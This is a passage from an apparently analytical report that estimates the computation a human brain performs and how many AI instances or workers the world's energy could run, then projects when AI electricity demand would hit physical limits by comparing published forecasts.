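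Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed him, he compared making these estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, although a better design might need far fewer.

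He did not claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "equivalent" to a brain, a notion he considered unclear, or that a computer of that speed would be intelligent without the right software. He also left out memory and the computation needed for training. He thought the experts who agreed to talk to him might favour low figures, which may have lowered his estimate.

| Source | FLOP/s for one brain | What the figure means |
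|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ (10¹³ to 10¹⁷) | Enough to match the brain's performance |
| Shiller | 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's figure |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | 10¹⁵ in one section, 3 × 10¹⁵ in another | Carlsmith's figure, rounded differently |
| Sharma | 10¹⁶ (10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷) | Signals at synapses, counted as operations |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043* | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | Assumed need of a human-level AI |

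The agreement among these five figures is less impressive than it seems, because two of them are copies of Carlsmith's. The upper end of Sharma's range is 10¹⁷ in most of the paper but 10¹⁸ in the section on uncertainty.

Copying a brain could take much more computation than matching its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the hardware needed for emulation as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. It cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. At the top of that range, the running example would supply less than a millionth of the computation needed to emulate one brain.

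### From FLOP/s to brain-equivalents

The table divides each ceiling by four values for the brain.

| Ceiling | FLOP/s | At 10¹³ per brain | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁶ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 2026 chips | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| Running example, CMOS ceiling, today's losses | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
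| Running example, CMOS ceiling in FP4, cooling losses only | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Sharma, all present energy use | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| *GATE*, central | 6.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10¹³ |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | 3.2 × 10³² | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

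At Carlsmith's central value, the running example provides one brain-equivalent for every 25 people alive. With chips at the CMOS ceiling, it could provide more than a trillion brain-equivalents, but only if the chips worked on 4-bit numbers and never waited for data. With today's losses, the total would fall to 39 billion, or about five per person.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the number of virtual workers at 10¹⁷, while Sharma divides 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain to get 2 billion brain-equivalents. The first count is 50 million times the second. The two estimates of FLOP/s per brain differ by only a factor of three, and the remaining factor of 16 million comes from the difference between the compute ceilings.

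The estimate of how much computation a brain does matters much more when estimating a range for a single ceiling. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, while improving 2026 chips to the CMOS ceiling adds only two. Even if every assumption about energy and chips is right, Sharma's figure of 2 billion brains' worth of AI could be anywhere from 200 million to 2 trillion.

If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2026 chips would need 1 kilowatt to do it. The electricity would cost about $730 a year at the price in Epoch AI's cost model, and the total would be about $10,500 a year with the chips and buildings included.

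### Counting running models

A different method starts from AI models that already exist. A language model does about two operations per token for each active parameter (each weight it uses on that token), so the computation one instance needs is:

FLOP/s per instance = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

A model with 10¹¹ active parameters generating 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s each, the running example supports 33 billion instances.

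The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their 2026 models, but energy per token is a reasonable substitute. Litowitz and colleagues' figures imply 1.8 joules per token. At that rate, an instance generating 50 tokens a second would draw 90 watts, and 326 gigawatts would run 3.6 billion instances. That is about a ninth of the first count, and it may be too low for a typical model.

Both counts assume that chips generate text as efficiently as they train models. *Position* reports small-batch measurements of only 3.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule at the chip. At that efficiency, and allowing for the energy used by the rest of the data centre, the 33 billion instances would fall to roughly 500 million, though large modern services should be more efficient.

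Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A model stores data about every token in its context, which is the text it has read and written so far. The running example could power 72 million Rubin chips, at 4,500 watts per chip including its share of the rest of the site's power use. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of 21 billion gigabytes. Suppose the stored data take 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for a recent design. If 33 billion instances shared the memory equally, each would have room for only about 6,000 tokens, or some 5,000 words.

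| Context per instance | Memory needed | Instances that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,300 tokens | 0.63 GB | 33 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 GB | 2.1 billion |
| 1 million tokens | 100 GB | 210 million |

These counts leave out the memory for the model's weights, which many instances can share. An agent that works for days on a large project might need a million tokens of context, so memory limits could cut the number of such agents to less than a hundredth of the number calculated from FLOP/s alone. Moving old data to slower storage or summarising it would allow more agents to run.

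Memory would be a much bigger problem if every brain-equivalent had learned different things and needed its own weights. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the running example's chips could hold only 210,000 separate brains, although they could do the arithmetic for 330 million. Sharma's figure for the brain's memory, 10¹⁵ bytes, would reduce that to 21,000. The large counts of brain-equivalents therefore describe many copies of a few minds much better than a population of individuals. Carlsmith mentions that memory also constrained a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store its synapses and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

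### When an instance counts as a worker

Fifty tokens a second is about fifteen times as fast as a person speaks. But models that reason at length before answering may use most of their tokens on reasoning that the user never sees. If nine tokens in ten go to reasoning, finished text comes out at five tokens a second, only slightly faster than speech. With long reasoning, each instance finishes fewer tasks, though the power can still run the same number of instances.

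Instances can also work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so an instance that is always busy puts in the hours of 4.4 people. A rough conversion is:

workers = instances × 4.4 × share of time busy × useful work per hour compared with a person's

The last factor is the hardest to measure and can be zero. An instance replaces a worker only if it can do the whole job to a standard an employer would accept, including noticing its own mistakes and dealing with the unexpected. If people still have to do a tenth of the job, each person can complete at most ten times as much as before, however many instances help.

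Energy per task gives a check that doesn't depend on model size. The IEA's figure for an agent's task that involves reasoning is about 50 watt-hours. At that rate, the running example's 2,860 TWh would power 57 trillion tasks a year, or about 19 a day for every person on Earth. If each task replaced ten minutes of human work, together they would replace as many hours as 4.8 billion full-time workers work in a year, which is more than today's global workforce. The ten minutes is an assumption, and people would run out of suitable tasks long before reaching that total unless AI could take over entire jobs.

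*Explosive growth from AI automation* gives reasons why an AI worker might be worth more than its share of brain-equivalents. Developers can copy their best system as often as they like, instead of hiring people of mixed ability. Software may also keep improving after it reaches human level. But physical work also requires machines such as industrial robots, which the paper puts at around $100,000 each. It also estimates that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, almost a third of the running example's count.

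### Stiefel and Coggan's energy objection

Two neuroscientists argue that the whole project is impossible with today's kind of chip. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate that a superintelligence would need up to 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, which is 400 billion times humanity's primary energy use. Their formula is:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of a human brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same work. The machine must have s times the combined intelligence of G people. The paper sets G at 8 billion, the world's population, and s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

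The result depends almost entirely on f, which the paper sets at 2.7 × 10¹³. This value comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. The project's computer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same slow pace would take 2.7 gigawatts. Simulating it in real time would take about 30,000 times that power.

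Stiefel and Coggan write that 2.7 gigawatts is 900 million times the power of a brain, but dividing it by 12 watts gives 225 million, so their totals are four times too high. An earlier version of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, reached a total a hundred times lower. It set G at 8 million by assuming that 1 percent of people spend 10 percent of their lives planning and coordinating human activity. It also made the simulation ten times slower than eight hours implies, which partly offset the smaller G.

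The choice of benchmark affects the result far more than a factor of four does. By the paper's figures, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, which is 440 million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The running example's entire ceiling would support only three-quarters of one such simulation. The supercomputer was also far less efficient than a 2026 AI chip. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions.

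| Assumptions | Three times one brain | Three times all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| With f corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| Same simulation at 10¹² FLOP per joule | 1.3 × 10¹² W | 1.1 × 10²² W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 2026 chips | 3 kW | 24 TW |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, CMOS ceiling with today's losses | 25 W | 200 GW |

The third row is generous because it assumes the simulation could run on 8-bit numbers, which it probably couldn't. The main disagreement is over whether intelligence needs this much biological detail. Stiefel and Coggan think it does, because a single neuron can perform complex computations and its internal chemistry affects what it does. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They concede that leaving out precise biological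 detail might reduce the computation by a factor of 1,000, but consider that far too little.

This assumption is weak. The Blue Brain Project simulated biology to study it, so the energy it used is a poor guide to the energy thinking requires. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would also take vastly more energy than using the calculator. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) had already argued that AI's energy needs may be largely unrelated to those of brain emulation, since a program could work directly with high-level concepts instead of imitating billions of neural firings.

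A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues instead that AI and the brain perform mostly the same computations because the task determines the solution. The comment cites studies in which language models developed activity similar to the brain's. If that is right, it counts against Stiefel and Coggan, because those models have none of the cell biology that makes the simulation require so much computation.

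The objection is stronger for the more ambitious target. Even at Carlsmith's central figure, tripling the combined computation of all human brains would take 24 terawatts with 2026 chips, more than humanity's total energy use. But a superintelligence would hardly need to duplicate everyone's mental effort in seeing and walking. If the target is the earlier version's 8 million brains instead, the requirement falls to 24 gigawatts, less than the 30 gigawatts that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

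*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the estimate that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year, though it notes that the Blue Brain Project has since disbanded. The paper uses the claim to call for more research into hardware that works like the brain, but there is a good case for that research without the claim.

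### Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell is sceptical for a very different reason. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he claims the brain is about as good as physics allows in its combination of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. If he is right, computers that match the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve, which makes a sudden leap far beyond human intelligence less likely.

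Cannell divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long and assumes that each loses at least about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for every bit that passes. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring carrying about 10 bits a second. At that rate of loss, this takes 1 watt. He estimates that the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt to do their arithmetic reliably. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts in total, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

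The contest offered small prizes for checking this argument and drew more than a hundred comments. One winner calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum. The organiser, who was initially sympathetic to the argument, became "much more skeptical" and judged its model of wires likely to be invalid. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert likewise expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send a single bit.

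*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, another reply, quotes Cannell's attack on the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for estimating that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit. A 20-watt brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would achieve 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is 600,000 times below Forethought's figure for the Landauer limit, a gap close to Yudkowsky's estimate. But a commenter on the contest objects to all such comparisons because no test measures a brain's "synaptic operations" the way an engineer can measure how many multiplications a chip performs each second.

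Cannell's practical conclusion is better supported than his physics. Ordinary chips may never be much more efficient than the brain, even though physics would permit it. If the brain achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it is 50 times as efficient as a 2026 data centre. Chips at the CMOS ceiling would be 24 times as efficient as the brain in arithmetic alone, but only 2.4 times as efficient with today's losses. With those losses and Sharma's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, they would be about a quarter as efficient as the brain.

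That doesn't make energy a barrier to human-level AI. Cannell thinks a brain-sized model could run on existing chips at about 1 kilowatt per copy, which matches the figure from Carlsmith's estimate. He adds that the world could support billions of copies without dramatically increasing its power production, but this is too optimistic, because each billion copies would need a terawatt, nearly a third of the world's electricity.

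A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* dismisses the dispute over wires because even an AI that used 1,000 times the brain's power would be affordable. Such an AI would use 20 kilowatts of electricity, costing about $1.70 an hour, though the chips would cost far more. Even if no computer could ever match the brain on less than 20 watts, the running example's 326 gigawatts could power 16 billion brain-equivalents, about two for every person alive.

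## When AI's electricity demand would reach the limits

If AI's electricity use keeps growing at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a limit is:

years to a limit = ln(limit ÷ present demand) ÷ growth rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is continuous, as if demand compounded at every moment instead of once a year. A continuous rate of 15 percent adds 16.2 percent over a year. For an ordinary yearly rate, such as 25 percent, the divisor is ln(1.25), or 0.223.

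The time AI's demand takes to reach a limit grows with the logarithm of that limit, so the limit's size matters little. At 15 percent growth, a limit ten times larger, such as 10 petawatts instead of 1, takes only ln(10) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 15 more years to reach. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it doubles the time to reach any limit.

### Dates at three growth rates

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. Figures published in 2026 give three growth rates to try from there: the 25 percent a year implied by the IEA's projection for 2030, the 50 percent growth of 2025, and the yearly doubling of power requirements that Ostrovsky reports. At 25 percent growth, AI would reach 10 percent of the world's 2025 electricity in:

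ln(2,860 TWh ÷ 155 TWh) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 2.92 ÷ 0.223 ≈ 13 years

| Limit | Multiple of AI's 2025 use | At 25 percent a year | At 50 percent | At 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of world electricity | 18 | 2038 | 2032 | 2029 |
| All world electricity | 185 | 2048 | 2038 | 2033 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.8 million | 2097 | 2065 | 2048 |

The yearly doubling in the right-hand column is already in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so doubling every year would mean adding 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 60 in 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* cites analysts who estimate that memory makers' current output can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling, those servers would need 30 to 35 gigawatts, little more than half of what doubling would add in 2027.

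The limit also rises as electricity supply grows. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world consumption will rise by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. To allow for this, the formula must use the difference between the growth rates of AI demand and total supply. If supply grew by 3.5 percent a year, AI demand growing at 25 percent would reach a 10 percent share in 2040 instead of 2038.

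That correction is small only while AI grows much faster than everything else. The IEA's report includes projections for all data centres up to 2035, which the agency calls exploratory:

| IEA case | 2030 | 2035 | Yearly growth, 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off (strong AI adoption, bottlenecks resolved) | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh | 10 percent |
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh | 5 percent |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh | 3 percent |
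| Headwinds (slow adoption, local constraints) | 833 TWh | 942 TWh | 2.5 percent |

Data centres would reach 2,860 TWh in 2041 if the Lift-Off growth rate continued, and in about 2054 if the Base rate continued. In the Base case, however, their share of the world's electricity would rise slowly, from about 3 percent in 2035 to 10 percent a century later if supply kept growing by 3.5 percent a year.

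Gartner, a market research firm, expects somewhat faster growth. It forecasts that data centres' consumption will rise 26 percent in 2026, from 447 to 565 TWh, and pass 1,200 TWh by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. This implies that growth will slow to about 21 percent a year after 2026. Both forecasters expect growth to slow long before AI uses a tenth of the world's electricity, mainly because of equipment shortages and uncertainty about what customers will pay for. The IEA says growth could be faster after 2030, once factories have caught up.

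### Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years

Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin apply the same formula to much larger limits in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They write it as t = k ÷ r, where r is the continuous growth rate and k is a coefficient for each limit. For a limit on yearly energy use, k is simply the logarithm of the limit divided by today's use. Their coefficients give these waiting times:

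| Limit | k at 15 percent growth | Years at 3 percent | Years at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion exhausts the oceans' deuterium | 22.0 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion to other stars reaches the speed of light | 35.5 | 1,343 | 237 |

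The last limit is the speed of light. A civilisation that settles the stars around it gains energy in proportion to the volume it occupies, so increasing its energy by 15 percent a year requires increasing its radius by 5 percent a year. Once the radius reaches 20 light-years, the frontier would have to move outwards at light speed, or one light-year per year.

Errors in the limits barely affect these results. Nachtrieb and Smith's heat limit is probably twice as high as it should be, but halving it only shortens the time until AI's electricity demand reaches it from 67 years to 62.

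A bigger problem is that the calculation starts from all human energy use, 633 exajoules a year, but applies the recent 15 percent growth rate of data centres. World energy use would then rise by 102 exajoules in the first year, about 68 times the electricity that all data centres used in 2024. Primary energy use actually grew by 1.7 percent in 2025.

Data centres' own consumption in 2024 was 1.5 exajoules. Starting from that figure gives:

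ln(5,474,000 EJ ÷ 1.5 EJ) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 101 years

The sunlight limit therefore moves from 61 years away to 101, and the heat limit from 67 to 107. The paper's simulation avoids the mistake by growing AI's energy use at 15 percent and all other energy use at 2 percent. In that simulation, the deuterium lasts until about 2200, roughly 30 years longer than the formula gives when it starts from all energy use.

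Nachtrieb and Smith also count all data-centre electricity as AI's, though AI-focused sites used only about a third of it in 2025. Starting from that smaller figure would delay the limits by several years. But demand at those sites is growing much faster than 15 percent a year. If it kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would reach the sunlight limit in 2065, about 20 years earlier than Nachtrieb and Smith calculate.

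No correction can justify the assumption that growth stays constant. World energy use rose about 3.6-fold in the 60 years after 1964. Growing at 15 percent for 101 years would multiply data centres' use by 3.6 million. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI first, but their model includes none of them. These include higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on, which some experts expect by 2032. The model's dates are best read as evidence that 15 percent growth must end within about a century, which is a weaker conclusion than their warning that civilisation is approaching the limits.

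They make a nearer prediction as well, that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. On their figures, AI had 1.5 percent of the total in 2024, and world electricity use has recently grown at 2.9 percent a year. If the rest of the world continues at that rate, the two become equal after:

ln(98.5 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (0.15 − 0.029) ≈ 35 years

That date is 2059. It would be close to 2050, at 2052, only if nobody else's consumption grew. By coincidence, counting only AI-focused data centres and using the IEA's 25 percent growth rate also gives 2052.

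The cost makes all of these dates doubtful. In 2059, AI's half would be about 8.5 terawatts. At today's prices, owning and running data centres that use that much power would cost nearly $90 trillion a year, three-quarters of what the world economy now produces.

### Power for the largest training runs

The power needed to train a single leading model has grown faster than AI's total consumption. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI (the electricity industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, found that the power for the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts, according to the same report.

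To forecast the next few years, EPRI and Epoch AI broke that growth into parts:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in training time)

Computation for the largest runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. The forecast assumes that efficiency will improve by 33 to 52 percent a year and that runs will lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year. Dividing 4.2 by both growth factors gives power growth of 2.3-fold a year at the high ends of these ranges and 2.9-fold at the low ends.

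A company can do more computation with the same power by training a model for longer. Training runs used to lengthen by 25 to 50 percent a year, but many now exceed 100 days. Developers are reluctant to wait much longer, since a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished. As runs stop getting longer, the power they need has to rise faster to keep computation growing at the same rate.

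Epoch AI concludes that the largest training run in 2030 will probably need 4 to 16 gigawatts. As a rough check, 150 megawatts growing 2.2-fold a year for five years comes to 7.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power, and it is least sure about the upper end of the range.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that power construction in the United States is likely to support training runs of around 10 gigawatts, so a lack of energy will probably not stop growth in training before 2030. An earlier Epoch AI analysis similarly estimated that the power supply could support 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single campus, or 2 to 45 gigawatts across a network of sites training one model together. The New Carlisle campus has already passed 1 gigawatt.

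In the Cognitive Kardashev paper, Sharma concludes that training the largest models will outgrow any reasonable global energy budget by the mid-2030s unless chips become much more efficient. Sharma fitted a trend to twelve leading models released since 2012 and found that training computation had grown 3.5-fold a year. The projection starts from a 2026 training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which at 10¹² FLOP per joule uses 83 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as Estonia uses in several days.

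If efficiency stayed fixed, a single training run would use a tenth of the world's yearly electricity by 2034 and all of it by 2036, so Sharma's arithmetic is correct. The starting point may be too low. EPRI puts Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and starting from that model would make both dates about a year earlier.

Efficiency will improve, but Sharma's condition requires it to improve faster than it has been. Continuing the 3.5-fold trend to 2035 means 80,000 times as much computation. Sharma considers this feasible if the energy for training rises up to a thousandfold and efficiency about a hundredfold. A hundredfold gain in nine years is 67 percent a year, while Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40 percent a year. At 40 percent, efficiency would rise only 21-fold by 2035, and the largest run would need about 330 TWh,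 more than a quarter of what the IEA's Base case expects all data centres to use that year. The date at which one run would take a tenth of the world's electricity would move from 2034 to 2037.

A separate calculation from EPRI's trend gives almost the same date. If the largest run's power kept growing 2.2-fold a year from 150 megawatts, it would reach 326 gigawatts in 2035. That growth rate already includes past improvements in efficiency, so ordinary progress in chips can't keep the trend within reasonable limits for more than a few extra years.

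But other limits would end the trend sooner. The largest training run can't use more power than all AI data centres combined, and it would reach that limit in about 2035 if their capacity grew by 25 percent a year, or 2039 if it grew by 50 percent. Companies also need capacity for customers and experiments. A 326-gigawatt training cluster would cost roughly $9 trillion at present prices, more than twice the $3.9 trillion that the IEA expects the whole industry to invest in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Epoch AI likewise regards the cost of training as the main uncertainty after 2030. Growth in training power will probably slow to the rate of AI's total electricity use during the 2030s, long before training one model takes a tenth of the world's supply.

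### Earlier forecasts of computing's energy use

Forecasters have predicted before that computing's energy demand would exceed the world's supply. In 2015 two American industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, published a chart in *Rebooting the IT Revolution* projecting that by about 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produced. A later version of the chart, in the research corporation's 2021 *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, projected that computing's energy use would double about every three years while world energy production grew by about 2 percent a year.

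The 2040 date assumed that the energy needed to process each bit would stay at a fixed benchmark. The industry bodies published the chart to argue for research into more efficient chips, so it showed what would happen without progress. However, people often repeated the date as a prediction.

If computing's energy use had doubled every three years, it would have grown tenfold between 2015 and 2025. Data centres' electricity use grew only about two and a half times, from roughly 200 TWh to 485 TWh. At that slower pace, data centres would not match the world's energy production until about 2110. The chart also covered computing outside data centres, so the comparison is imperfect, but the energy use of those other devices did not grow tenfold either.

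In a more detailed 2015 forecast, *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of the equipment maker Huawei estimated that data centres, networks and personal devices together would use 21 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, with a best case of 8 percent and a worst case of 51 percent. For data centres alone, they expected about 3,000 TWh, with a range from 1,100 to nearly 8,000. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is now about 950 TWh. Even after the AI boom, both this and its Lift-Off case are below Andrae and Edler's best case. Andrae later lowered the forecast substantially.

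Andrae and Edler mostly scaled electricity use with data traffic and assumed only moderate gains in efficiency. Traffic did grow rapidly, but efficiency improved faster than they expected. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in data centres had risen 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while the electricity they used had risen by 6 percent. The energy used per unit of computing had therefore fallen by about 20 percent a year.

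Much of this gain came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms, where machines often sat idle, into large shared data centres. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI can't repeat this, since the leading AI companies already use the most efficient kind of building. According to the IEA, companies' own data centres had an average PUE of 1.89 in 2025, compared with 1.13 for the largest cloud operators. Bringing all the remaining company sites down to 1.13 would save about 46 TWh, less than a tenth of all data-centre electricity. Moving their work to busier servers would save more, but companies could do that only once.

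The efficiency gains still available to AI come mostly from chips and software. The IEA estimates that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 30 to 40 percent a year, though the rate is gradually slowing. It also cites research finding that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. Both are faster than the 20 percent annual improvement that kept data centres' electricity use almost flat in the 2010s. Yet electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, because developers used the savings to build larger models and users gave them longer tasks. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal.

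The hardest thing to forecast is how long demand will keep growing faster than efficiency. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) projects that American AI data centres will use 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, about 10 percent of the country's electricity. When efficiency improves rapidly over time in the model, demand falls to levels that the paper describes as implausibly low. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4 percent of American electricity by the end of 2030, close to the roughly 9 percent implied by the model's figure for that year. Forecasts for 2050 are much less certain because they depend on 20 more years of progress in chips and software.

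Recent estimates have also been too low. In August 2025 EPRI put the capacity of American AI data centres at 5 gigawatts, which implies about 10 gigawatts worldwide if the United States has half the total, as Epoch AI assumed. Five months later, Epoch AI used chip sales to estimate 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Part of the difference is that the industry grew in between and the later estimate includes chips that were not yet running, but the earlier figure was probably also too low. At 25 percent growth, tripling the starting figure brings every date forward by only five years. An error in the growth rate changes the dates far more. If AI's electricity use grew by 10 percent a year instead of 25, it would reach a tenth of the world's 2025 supply in 2056 instead of 2038.

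## How far growth could go before energy stops it

Energy use that keeps compounding reaches any physical limit within a few generations. But some growth economists argue that these limits are so distant that AI could make the world economy vastly larger before reaching them.

### From AI workers to explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They call growth explosive when world output rises in one year to more than 30 percent above its previous peak.

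The argument starts with the limit that labour places on growth. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not to produce more workers, because population grows at its own pace. AI that could do any worker's job would remove this limit, since buying more chips would add more labour.

Growth models predict that this change would make growth accelerate. In a simple version, output is:

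output = A × K^β

K is all the inputs that investment can increase, which now include AI workers, and A is productivity, which research raises. More output funds more AI workers and more research, and both raise output again. Ideas become harder to find over time, but US data suggest that research still adds about 0.32 to the exponent. Growth accelerates if β plus this 0.32 exceeds 1, so β must be above 0.68. Economists usually put β at 1, because doubling every input should double output.

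Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30 percent a year with no new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. At $15,000 each, people would have to save and invest about 20 percent of output, which is an ordinary rate. That price assumes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can replace a worker. If it takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. If the price of computation kept halving every two and a half years, the cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years.

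The paper's figure of 10¹⁷ virtual workers includes only the energy needed for their computing. Even if each worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, the paper estimates that the workforce could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. It concludes that fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to block explosive growth this century.

The figure of 3 to 4 orders of magnitude is easy to check. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries 9,200 times the energy people use. People use about 2.3 kilowatts each today, so at the same rate per worker, sunlight could support 75 trillion workers, less than a thousandth of the 10¹⁷. That rate is fairly generous for a virtual worker, because matching a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 1 kilowatt with 2026 chips, which leaves more than half for robots, buildings and materials.

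### How long the room would last

If energy use grew as fast as output, at 30 percent a year, it would reach the sunlight limit in:

ln(9,200) ÷ ln(1.30) ≈ 9.13 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 35 years

| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 30 percent growth | Years at 15 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*'s heat budget | 84 | 17 | 32 |
| Solar panels on all deserts | 100 | 18 | 33 |
| Solar panels on all land | 280 | 21 | 40 |
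| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,200 | 35 | 65 |

Thirty-five years is long enough for explosive growth to transform the world. If energy use per dollar stayed the same, output would also have grown 9,200-fold, to about $135 million a year for each person now alive. The economy would already be 84 times larger after 17 years, when energy use reached *GATE*'s heat budget. So Erdil and Besiroglu are right that physical limits wouldn't prevent explosive growth.

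Their paper also describes the limits as too far away to constrain growth this century, but that is true only if explosive growth starts late or ends early. If it began in 2040, energy use would reach the heat budget in 2057 and the sunlight limit in 2075.

The 15 percent column shows what would happen if energy use grew only half as fast because each dollar of output needed less and less energy. But most models that predict explosive growth also predict that it accelerates. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the sunlight limit in 13 years.

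Land might run out before sunlight. By the paper's figures, towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold before filling it. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take 16 years.

### The ceiling inside GATE

*GATE* applies its ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year through a formula:

usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ ceiling)

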